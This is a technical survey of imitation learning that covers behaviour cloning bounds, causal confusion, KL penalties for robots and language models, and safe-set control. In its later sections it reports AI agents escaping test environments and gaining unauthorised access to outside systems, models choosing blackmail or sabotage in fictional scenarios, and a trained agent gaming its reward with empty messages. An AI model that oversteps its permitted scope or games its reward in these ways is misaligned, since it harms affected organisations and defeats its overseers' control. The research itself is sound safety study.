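Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that part of the quadratic growth in error comes from the choice of loss and from measuring errors one step at a time. They measured errors over whole walks instead. The copy and the demonstrator pass through the same states until they first disagree, so a walk by the copy is as likely to contain an action the demonstrator would not have chosen as a walk by the demonstrator is to contain one the copy would not have chosen. Recordings of the demonstrator can therefore also be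 used to bound how often the copy goes wrong on its own.

Let $R$ be the largest total reward a walk can yield and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. For a demonstrator who doesn't act at random, a copy trained with the logarithmic loss satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The length $T$ does not appear in this bound, but $R$ and $|\Pi|$ can depend on it. If the robot earns 1 for a completed delivery and nothing else, $R = 1$ and the bound does not depend on the length of the walk. If it earns up to 1 at every step, $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly. Both results assume that the family of policies does not grow with $T$, which is usually true when one network chooses the action at every step. If the robot could learn a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow in proportion to $T$, and with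 rewards at every step the bound would again be quadratic. This is why the result doesn't contradict Rajaraman and colleagues.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated walking figure and an Atari game. The copies did about equally well relative to their demonstrators at every length. However, the demonstrators were trained networks and each copy had the same architecture, so the family $\Pi$ was certain to contain the policy to be copied. In a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences required a more complex policy, the copies fell further short of their demonstrators as length increased.

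A few demonstrations may not be enough, even though the bound doesn't depend on length. With a million candidate policies, a tiny number for neural networks, and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for a delivery worth 1 is about $140/N$. With 20 demonstrations the bound is 7, which is uninformative because the robot can't lose more than 1. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 14,000 demonstrations.

Human demonstrators also tend to break these conditions. People don't always act the same way in the same situation, and Foster and colleagues prove that for them the shortfall can shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt N$. If each step is rewarded, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$. The imitation gap breaks another condition, because no policy available to the robot matches the person's. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied agents that see only part of their situation and found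 that the errors of behaviour cloning depended strongly on the length of the task. It suggests that this kind of mismatch may matter more than a shortage of data.

Human demonstrators also make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model a demonstrator who takes a corrupted action in a fraction $\eta$ of steps, and ask how many recordings a learner needs to match what the demonstrator would achieve without these mistakes. If the learner only has recordings, the number needed grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. With 100 steps, a mistake rate of 1% multiplies the number of recordings needed by about 2.7, and a rate of 5% multiplies it by about 170.

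### Copying a steering angle

Foster and colleagues' argument relies on the copy choosing exactly the same action as the demonstrator. A copy can do this when the choice is between left and right, but a steering angle is a real number, so the copy will be off by a fraction of a degree at practically every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that a learner can estimate a smooth function ever more closely and still get the exact value wrong with probability 1. For continuous actions, we therefore need to know how a small deviation changes over time.

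In an *exponentially stable* system, the effect of a disturbance shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, as when a marble settles in a bowl. One might expect copying errors to fade in the same way. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they may not, even if the machine is stable both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be an error that a learner can achieve on the demonstrator's own states with $N$ demonstrations. If the copy is a smooth function of the current state, some stable system makes its error in use at least proportional to

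$$\min\{1.05^{T}\varepsilon_N,\; c\},$$

where $c$ depends on how smooth the copy is. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

The proof uses two machines that look identical in the recordings. With one choice of its parameters, the sideways drift $x$ changes at each step according to

$$x' = 1.5x + 0.75y + u \;\text{ (machine A)}, \qquad x' = -0.875x + 0.75y + u \;\text{ (machine B)},$$

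where $y$ is a second coordinate and $u$ is the control. Machine A is stable when left alone because its drift changes $y$, which then pushes the drift back. On both machines the demonstrator's control includes $-0.75y$, and a faithful copy reproduces this term. It cancels the push from $y$ that kept machine A stable.

The copy must now correct the drift itself by adding some multiple $ax$ to the control, but $a$ cannot be learned from the recordings because the demonstrator never drifts. The drift shrinks on machine A only if $a$ is between −2.5 and −0.5, and on machine B only if $a$ is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value works for both. Even with the best compromise, the drift grows by about 19% per step on either machine, and a deviation of one millimetre exceeds five metres after 50 steps in this simplified model. Doing nothing would be stable on both machines, but it would not reproduce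 what the demonstrator does.

In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of such a system, the copy's behaviour got worse during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell. Random controls did better than every learned policy. The result is even worse for machines that are unstable when left alone, such as a hovering helicopter. If such a system has enough dimensions, the error can grow like $2^T$ for any method that learns only from demonstrations.

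There are several ways to avoid the result of the theorem for stable systems. A learner that knows how the machine responds can rule out destabilising policies. Recordings spread widely enough around the demonstrator's usual path also help, because they show how the demonstrator corrects deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies this kind of data collection. Adding noise to the robot's movements while a person steers it can produce such data, but at the edge of a loading dock the noise could cause a fall.

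Rounding the steering angle to a fixed grid would make exact matches possible again. Cao and Xie (2026) prove in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* that the effect of the rounding grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the machine is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition.

Another way to keep errors from growing exponentially is *action chunking*, in which the robot predicts several actions at once and carries them out without using new observations. This worked in Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation, and nearly all large robot-learning projects now use it. Lazzati and colleagues studied why it works, using 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. Part of the reason is that people's reactions are delayed, so what a person had seen ten steps earlier predicted their action better than what they saw at that moment.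 Compounding error seems to matter most when data are scarce. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that it played a significant role only with 100 demonstrations, the smallest number tested, which is still five times what the parcel robot has. The drawback of chunking is that a robot can't react to a ledge that comes into view halfway through a chunk.

### Copying the wrong cue

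A copy can also go wrong because it has learned the right actions for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which predicts the driver's recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until something else triggers the brake, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The same network does well if the designer covers the dashboard before training.

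This reliance on a cue that accompanies the demonstrator's action but doesn't cause it is called *causal confusion*. Testing the copy on held-out recordings can't reveal the problem, because the light and the braking go together in those recordings too. The link breaks only when the copy drives, because its own actions then determine what it sees.

De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in several simulated tasks by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the copy's input. These copies either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted held-out actions better than the other copies but played worse. The paper also reproduces other researchers' earlier results from a near-photorealistic driving simulator. A copy given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but when driving, it covered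 145 units of distance instead of 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely between runs.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studies a common failure in which a robot trained to copy a demonstrator just repeats the previous action. Suppose a careful visitor changes pace five times in a walk of 100 steps, including once to slow down before a dark stairwell. A robot that always repeats the previous action matches the visitor on 95% of steps but misses all five changes, which are the steps where the visitor's caution shows.

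Physical robots have the same problem. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that must pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, the horizontal pull occurred more often with a white background, so the robot could learn to choose its movement by the colour. A method called Cupid identified the demonstrations that caused the failures and rebalanced the data, after which the robot succeeded 84% of the time. According to *CofactVLA* (2026), models that control robots from images and written instructions can also disregard the instruction and act on a prominent object or a familiar layout instead.

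De Haan and colleagues train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset contains the true causes. They can do this by asking the demonstrator about states where the candidate policies disagree, or by running the candidates and comparing their rewards. In a building with drops, the second method would mean running a policy that ignores the floor.

Later methods need information that is less risky to collect. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting state of each demonstration and use the results to mask misleading inputs. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never masks a true cause, but they tested it only on two simple control systems. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where the demonstrator looked. This could suit the parcel robot, since a person who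 slows down near an opening has probably looked at it.

### Low average error and one fatal mistake

Two robots can copy a demonstrator with the same average error rate even though one makes much more dangerous mistakes. Suppose one in every 1,000 recorded steps is a turn away from an open edge. A robot that gets this turn wrong every time and everything else right has an error rate of 0.001, and in walks of 100 steps it goes over an edge about once in ten walks. Another robot could have the same error rate because it occasionally brushes against a wall, which only scratches its paint.

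A designer who doesn't know where the mistakes happen can conclude only that at most one walk in ten contains any mistake. Guaranteeing fewer than one fall in a million walks from this bound alone would require an error rate below one in 100 million steps. The designer could weight mistakes near edges more heavily in the loss, but that requires knowing where the edges are.

For continuous actions, the danger also depends on the controller that carries them out. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analyses robots in which a policy sets target positions and a separate controller moves the joints towards them. The bound on the probability of failure depends on the policy's error on held-out data and on how much the controller amplifies that error. A designer who compares controller settings by held-out error alone can therefore choose a more dangerous setting.

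Better copying can remove these errors, but even a perfect copy explores no further than the demonstrator did. Foster and colleagues construct an environment with a state that immediately reveals which of two policies is correct. The demonstrator never visits it, but a learner that deliberately goes there finds the right policy within a few episodes.

A perfect copy doesn't improve on the demonstrator either. If everyone in the 20 recordings walked past the workshop door, any probability the copy assigns to going in increases its loss, so the robot won't find the shortcut behind the door.

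## Penalising departures from demonstrated behaviour, including in language models

The parcel robot can find the shortcut through the workshop only by doing something that nobody did in the 20 recordings. A designer can allow this by starting the robot on the copied policy, letting it learn from reward, and penalising every departure from the copy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* makes a similar suggestion, which is to limit how far exploration strays from a demonstrated baseline. The penalty requires a measure of distance from the copied policy.

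### Measuring the departure

The usual measure is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*. Let $\pi_0$ be the copied policy and $\pi$ the new one. In a single state $s$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)} .$$

The divergence is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours actions that the copy rarely takes. If the copy opens the workshop door 1% of the times it passes, a policy that opens the door half the time diverges from the copy by 1.6 nats, and one that always opens it diverges by 4.6 nats.

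Over a whole episode, the divergence is the expected sum of these single-step amounts along the new policy's own path. The environment's probabilities cancel because they are the same for both policies. If $R$ is the total reward for an episode, the learner seeks

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is the price of one nat. If a delivery earns 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, always opening the workshop door costs 0.46 of a delivery per walk. A shortcut that allows one more delivery per walk is worth that price.

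At first the robot behaves like the copy, so it tries the door about once in 100 passes. This is much gentler than epsilon-greedy exploration, which might try any action anywhere. Researchers have also used the idea outside language models. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses learned models of behaviour to transfer or constrain parts of what an agent does.

### The usual sequence for language models

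For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The network first learns to predict large amounts of text. Developers then typically train it in three stages:

1. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the network learns to predict demonstrations of good responses. This is behaviour cloning applied to text.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns from comparisons between pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher score.
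3. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses and learns to earn higher scores, minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is often the fine-tuned model from the first stage.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning on demonstrations as the standard way to make a model follow its developer's written specification. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents about the specification they trained on beforehand. The demonstrations alone therefore didn't determine how the models behaved in situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

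The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty in the third stage, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model. Training programs often estimate the penalty at each token as $\lambda$ times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for that token, and add the reward model's score at the end.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, stated that all cutting-edge language models were trained with such a penalty. Researchers have since questioned whether the penalty is worthwhile. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small model trained on mathematics averaged 53.4% accuracy with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *APO* (2025) reports that a model for images and text picked up reasoning more quickly without the penalty, but its reasoning later deteriorated and it did worse on general tests.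 Both comparisons measured the models' abilities, not the harm they might cause.

The 2026 textbook still describes the penalty as typical, but it is unclear which leading developers use it. OpenAI's list of changes to its reinforcement learning after the 2026 incidents doesn't mention it, and neither does Anthropic's August 2026 post on its alignment work.

### What it costs to make a rare disaster common

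Suppose the robot can save time by driving along the open edge of the loading dock, which endangers people working below. The reward counts only deliveries. The copy takes this route with probability one in a million per episode. A new policy that takes it half the time, and otherwise behaves like the copy, has a divergence of

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}}\approx 6.2\ \text{nats}.$$

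The dangerous route has become 500,000 times as likely, for less than four times the divergence of opening the workshop door half the time.

A large enough reward will pay for this. The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty has a known form, which *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses in a proof:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda}}{Z},$$

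where $y$ is a whole course of action and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every other course of action earns the same reward, the result depends on how much more the dangerous route earns.

| Extra reward from the dangerous route | Share of episodes in which the robot takes it | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| $5\lambda$ | 0.015% | 0.0006 nats |
| $10\lambda$ | 2.2% | 0.2 nats |
| $13.8\lambda$ | 50% | 6.2 nats |
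| $20\lambda$ | 99.8% | 13.8 nats |

When the extra reward doubles from $10\lambda$ to $20\lambda$, the robot goes from rarely taking the route to normally taking it. The designer could raise $\lambda$, but would have to know in advance how much reward a harmful shortcut might bring, and a higher $\lambda$ would also increase the penalty for the workshop door.

A more careful copy helps surprisingly little. If the copy takes the dangerous route once in a billion episodes instead of once in a million, a policy that takes the route half the time diverges from the copy by only 9.7 nats. At once in a trillion, the divergence is 13.1 nats. The route is ruled out only if the copy gives it a probability of exactly zero, because the divergence is then infinite for any policy that ever takes it.

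### Zeros that 20 demonstrations can't justify

A neural network that turns scores into action probabilities with the usual softmax function gives every action at least a tiny probability. A table of recorded frequencies, however, gives probability zero to every action that people happened not to take in the states they visited. Most of these zeros are unjustified, because they rule out harmless actions, such as going through the workshop door, as strictly as dangerous ones, such as stepping off the edge of the dock.

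Twenty walks are too few to justify a very small probability. *Laplace's rule of succession*, a simple way to estimate the probability of something that hasn't happened yet, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After 20 walks in which nobody used the edge, it gives a probability of 1/22, or about 4.5%. If the copy uses that estimate, the penalty for taking the edge half the time is 0.9 nats instead of 6.2. A network may reach a much lower figure by generalising, but we can't confirm that figure from the recordings.

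Behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss is meant to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\text{demonstrator}\,\|\,\text{copy})$, whereas the penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{copy})$. Cohen and colleagues point out that both can be tiny while $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{demonstrator})$ is infinite. Suppose the demonstrator never drives along the edge and the copy does so once in a million episodes. The first divergence is then about a millionth of a nat. A new policy identical to the copy incurs no penalty, but its divergence from the demonstrator is infinite because it sometimes drives along the edge.

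The penalty depends on how rare an action was in the demonstrations, but rare actions aren't always dangerous. If people opened the door to the workshop and the door to an empty lift shaft equally rarely, the robot gets the same penalty for opening either one.

Rarity may indicate danger, because people tend to move more consistently near a hazard. Suppose the copy's steering angle follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The penalty for shifting the average angle by $x$ is then $x^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats per step. In an open hall where people wandered and $\sigma$ is 10 degrees, the penalty for a 10-degree shift is half a nat. Beside a ledge where everyone held a steady line and $\sigma$ is 2 degrees, it is 12.5 nats. But if only three of the 20 walks passed that ledge, the estimate of $\sigma$ there is poor.

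### Moving the anchor and changing the measure

Some training methods update the reference policy as the learner improves. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does so periodically to keep training stable while leaving room for improvement. These updates weaken the tie to the demonstrations. If the reference stays fixed, the robot takes a dangerous route worth an extra $5\lambda$ in about one episode in 6,700. If the robot instead trains to the optimum and adopts the resulting policy as its new reference each round, 77% of its episodes are dangerous after three rounds.

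A fixed anchor has the opposite drawback of preserving some of the copy's faults. According to *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a learner near the optimum of reward minus penalty can make bad outputs less likely only by lowering that total. If the copy sometimes turns towards the dock, the penalty discourages the robot from eliminating those turns completely.

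A designer could instead limit *total variation distance*, which Cohen and colleagues consider. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. A limit of 0.01 would let the robot drive along the edge in up to 1% of episodes, even if the copy rightly gave that behaviour zero probability. A finite limit on KL divergence would prevent this.

A related method, *quantilisation*, limits how many times more likely the new policy can make any course of action than the copy does. With a limit of 100, a one-in-a-million disaster can't become more common than one in 10,000, however large the reward. This would solve the problem in the table above if the one-in-a-million figure were correct. With Laplace's estimate of 1/22, the same limit would let the robot use the edge in every episode.

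### Why more demonstrations may barely help

One might expect that a sufficiently large set of demonstrations would solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that even for an ideal imitator, it may not. Their imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave. It gives each one a starting weight of $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of the program that computes it, and updates the weights as it watches. Its prediction $\xi$ is the weighted average of all the hypotheses. The argument runs as follows:

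1. Take an event $E$ that has never happened, such as the building's first power cut, and any hypothesis about how people behave.
2. Construct a twin of that hypothesis in which people behave identically until $E$ and then do whatever earns the robot's reward. The recordings can't distinguish the twins, because $E$ isn't in them.
3. The second program is longer only by the code needed to recognise $E$, compute the reward and search for a plan. If this takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the twin keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the original's weight.
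4. After $E$, the imitator therefore gives at least that share of its prediction to reward-seeking behaviour. An agent can switch to such behaviour for a one-off cost of roughly $\Delta$ bits.

The theorem states that for any value $v$ below the best attainable, some policy achieves more than $v$ after $E$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\;\lesssim\; d+K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h)),$$

where $\lesssim$ again ignores a constant factor. $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the agent's reward criterion, $\xi(h)$ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a constant for the search and bookkeeping code.

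Neither the number of demonstrations nor the length of the episode appears in this bound, and it doesn't matter how safe the demonstrators were. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already happened, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

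The theorem leaves open whether a tight KL limit would work. A limit of 20 nats is about 29 bits, less than four characters of ordinary program text, and a search procedure would presumably need many more. But the theorem does show that more demonstrations alone don't justify relaxing a tight limit. Because the ideal imitator is impossible to compute, the result can only suggest what might go wrong in a real network.

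### The teacher who stopped talking

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a model trained only to predict text, played the student and served as the reference policy for the teacher. After each of the student's replies, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive another program rated the reply. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

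They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token and couldn't find a workable weight. At low weights, once the agent discovered a strategy with high reward, the reward swamped the penalty. When they raised the weight enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything. They replaced the penalty with a hard budget for the teacher's divergence over an episode, set at 20 nats in three runs and 10 in four. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because the agent had learned too little.

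With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student tended to reply with an empty message too, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and keeping exchanges short left room for more of them. The teacher used much of its budget to start the run of empty messages and almost none to continue it. With 10 nats, it used almost its whole budget on sending empty messages but couldn't keep the run going reliably.

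Cohen and colleagues asked another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to compare pairs of transcripts.

| Pair compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model and 10-nat teacher | Reference, 84.7% | Reference, 71.0% |
| Reference model and 20-nat teacher | Reference, 88.7% | Reference, 96.0% |
| 10-nat teacher and 20-nat teacher | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

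A budget of 10 nats averages only about 0.04 per token over 256 tokens, but it is enough for the trained teacher to always do something that the model of human behaviour would do in one of about 22,000 ($e^{10}$) conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher differed more from the people who produced the data than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as common as in shorter ones in the 10-nat runs, and more common in the 20-nat runs.

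The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can use a small budget to push a predictive model into simple behaviour that people rarely show. The theorem also needs reward-maximising behaviour to tend to be simple, and the experiment isn't evidence for that because silence is simple anyway. The harm was that the teacher was unhelpful, and the model had learned from an enormous amount of text rather than a few careful demonstrations.

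### A copy that forbids what people might never do

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. For example, if it has three hypotheses about what people do at the top of a dark stairwell, it gives each action the lowest of the three probabilities.

| | Wait for light | Turn back | Walk on |
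|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Hypothesis C | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 |
| Lowest value | 0.70 | 0.049 | 0 |

An equal average of the three would give "walk on" a probability of about 1 in 3,000, whereas the lowest of the three values is zero. With the average, a large enough reward could still lead an agent to choose that action. The bottom row adds up to about 0.75, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help.

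The guarantee depends on the imitator keeping the demonstrator's true policy among its hypotheses. If that policy is there at the start and the imitator keeps enough alternatives, then with a probability the designer can choose in advance, the imitator never discards the true policy. The pessimistic probability of an action is then never higher than the demonstrator's own. Any policy within a given KL budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator, so the agent can't do anything the demonstrator would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda showed earlier that such an imitator asks for help less and less over time.

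With 20 demonstrations, the parcel robot would probably ask for help almost constantly. A single plausible hypothesis in which nobody uses the workshop door is enough to rule out the shortcut. Nobody has built the imitator as defined, because the calculation is intractable. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the set of plausible hypotheses with several trained networks, but they hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the networks might all miss the same possibility.

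### Agents that left their scope in 2026

In all these examples, reward favours something the demonstrators wouldn't do. Two developers reported this happening during training in 2026 publications. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes cybersecurity tests in July in which its agents left the environment meant to contain them and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report, OpenAI says that agents had sometimes earned reward during training for reaching a goal by means outside the task's scope. This behaviour became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the model mainly responsible for the incident.

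On 20 July, about five weeks before its detailed account of that incident, OpenAI published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a related problem in limited internal use of another model. That model, built for long tasks, posted a result on a public website although its instructions were to share it only internally. OpenAI paused access to the model.

Anthropic reported four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error gave the models internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none, and no prompt specified which systems were in scope. In a later simulation of the most serious case, the model involved took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

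Anthropic also tested whether faulty rewards could produce this kind of behaviour. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which the model could earn reward by cheating (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulated tests, the trained model attacked systems outside its task. Before this training, it had not misbehaved to the same degree.

The remedies included stating the permitted scope in every prompt, isolating and monitoring agents better, fixing training environments that reward cheating, and training models to remember their instructions during long tasks. OpenAI also planned to add training material on the risks of unauthorised access and to use reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour. Neither company listed human demonstrations of staying within scope among its training changes, although OpenAI's new material could include some.

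### Demonstrations with and without reasons

The closest test of such demonstrations is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). It studied a model that sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional scenarios where this would further its goal. Fine-tuning the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which a model had a similar opportunity and didn't take it reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%.

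Kutasov and colleagues then generated new responses under instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed the instructions before training. These responses more often explained why the harmful option was wrong, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data reduced it to about 1%.

A set of 3 million tokens worked about as well as one of 85 million. In the smaller set, the *user* faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal, as misconduct rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles. Training on the advice also gave the best overall result in a broader safety assessment, whereas training on scenarios close to the test risked improving little beyond behaviour on that test.

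For the parcel robot, this suggests recording both that a visitor stopped at the stairwell and why. A language model can learn from such an explanation directly, but a robot controller that receives only positions and sensor readings would need some way to use it.

In separate experiments, Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from training on written principles and high-quality responses persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used environments designed to teach harmlessness, so it didn't reward the model for breaking the rules. They don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where the training environment encourages it. Their demonstrations were also synthetic, and even the smallest set contained millions of tokens. None of the experiments described here tested whether a small set of human demonstrations, with or without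 a KL penalty, keeps an agent within its limits when crossing them would earn more reward.

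## Learning which states are safe and expanding from them

A KL penalty penalizes unusual actions whether they lead into the workshop or down the lift shaft. A designer can instead let the robot try any action but restrict where it may end up. The robot keeps a *safe set* of states that it treats as safe based on its evidence, and tries something new only if it has a plan for getting back into that set. Moldovan and Abbeel's condition was similar, but required a way back to a single home state. Here, the robot can return to any state from which it has finished the job before.

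### Starting from one successful trip

Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, developed this idea for tasks that repeat from the same starting state, such as laps of a race track. In ordinary *model predictive control*, a controller plans a few steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. Their learning version works as follows:

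1. Begin with one trip that reached the goal without breaking a constraint. The trip can be inefficient. For a racing car, a very slow lap will do.
2. Store every state on that trip, together with the cost of the rest of the trip from there, such as the number of steps left.
3. On the next trip, consider the plans of $N$ steps that respect all constraints and end in a stored state. Choose the plan with the lowest total cost, counting both its own steps and the stored cost from its final state.
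4. Carry out the first action and plan again.
5. If the trip reaches the goal, add its states to the safe set.

At each step, the controller therefore solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}h(x_k,u_k)+Q(x_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\; x_k\in\mathcal X,\;\; x_N\in\mathcal S ,$$

where $x_k$ is the state, $u_k$ the control and $h$ the cost of a step. The function $f$ gives the next state, $\mathcal X$ contains the states that the constraints allow, $\mathcal S$ is the safe set, and $Q(x)$ is the lowest cost of any recorded route from $x$ to the goal.

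Suppose one recorded walk from the entrance to the lift takes 100 steps and passes the workshop door with 30 steps to go, because the corridor runs all the way round the workshop. The robot plans ten steps ahead. When it reaches the door, its options include these:

| Ten-step plan | Where it ends | Steps from there to the lift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the corridor | Recorded part of the corridor | 20 | 30 |
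| Cut through the workshop | Recorded part of the corridor, behind the workshop | 9 | 19 |
| Explore the far corner of the workshop | No recorded state | Unknown | Not allowed |

The robot cuts through the workshop and finishes the trip in 89 steps. It then adds the workshop states it passed through to the safe set. Plans on later trips may end inside the workshop, so the robot can look for further shortcuts from there.

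### What the method guarantees

Rosolia and Borrelli prove that the robot always has an acceptable plan. If it has one now, then after the first action it can keep the remaining $N-1$ steps and add the action that an earlier trip took from the plan's final state. That action leads to another stored state, so the extended plan is also acceptable, and the same argument applies at every later step. They also prove that no trip scores worse on the control objective than the one before it. If the trips settle into a fixed route, the problem is strictly convex, and a further technical condition holds, then no stretch of the route can be improved with its endpoints fixed. In other problems, this holds only for small changes to the route.

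In their simulated example, a car has to drive round an obstacle and stop at a target. The first trip took 39 steps and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. In a harder version, the controller had to estimate the car's maximum acceleration while driving, and its route also came down to 16 steps.

These guarantees hold only if the controller knows exactly how each action changes the state and there are no random disturbances. If a wheel slips, the robot ends up in a state it didn't plan for, and the stored action may not work there. Rosolia and Borrelli state that disturbances void all the guarantees. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) restores guarantees for linear systems by computing a safe set in which the controller can keep the system despite the disturbances.

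A second assumption, that the controller knows the constraints $\mathcal X$, is harder to meet for the parcel robot because it requires knowing where the drops in the building are. The final state of the workshop plan is safe because someone has walked from there to the lift, but no one has demonstrated the steps through the workshop. If there is an unmarked pit along the way, the robot will fall in even though its plan ends in a recorded state.

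A recorded position is also an incomplete state, because the robot's state should include its speed, as the car's does. A visitor who strolled past the edge of the loading dock hasn't shown that a robot arriving at full speed can turn in time.

### Replacing exact knowledge with estimates

Most robots don't have an exact model of their own movement. *Safety Augmented Value Estimation from Demonstrations (SAVED)* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2019) kept the rule about ending in the safe set but learned the rest from data. Five neural networks predict the next state, and five more estimate the remaining cost. The networks' predictions differ most where data are scarce, so their spread indicates how uncertain the predictions are.

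SAVED treats a state as safe if it lies within a distance $\alpha$ of a state from a successful trip. It simulates each candidate plan several times in the learned model and discards the plan if any simulation ends outside the safe set, or if more simulations break a constraint than the designer allows. After a successful trip, SAVED adds the new states to the safe set. It drops very old states because the current policy may no longer be able to finish from them.

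A large $\alpha$ can be dangerous near a ledge. If people walked 30 centimetres from the edge of the dock and $\alpha$ is 50 centimetres, the safe set extends 20 centimetres beyond the edge. SAVED has a separate check for such cases, but the user has to supply the rule for deciding whether a state satisfies the constraints, and can't write one that covers unmarked drops.

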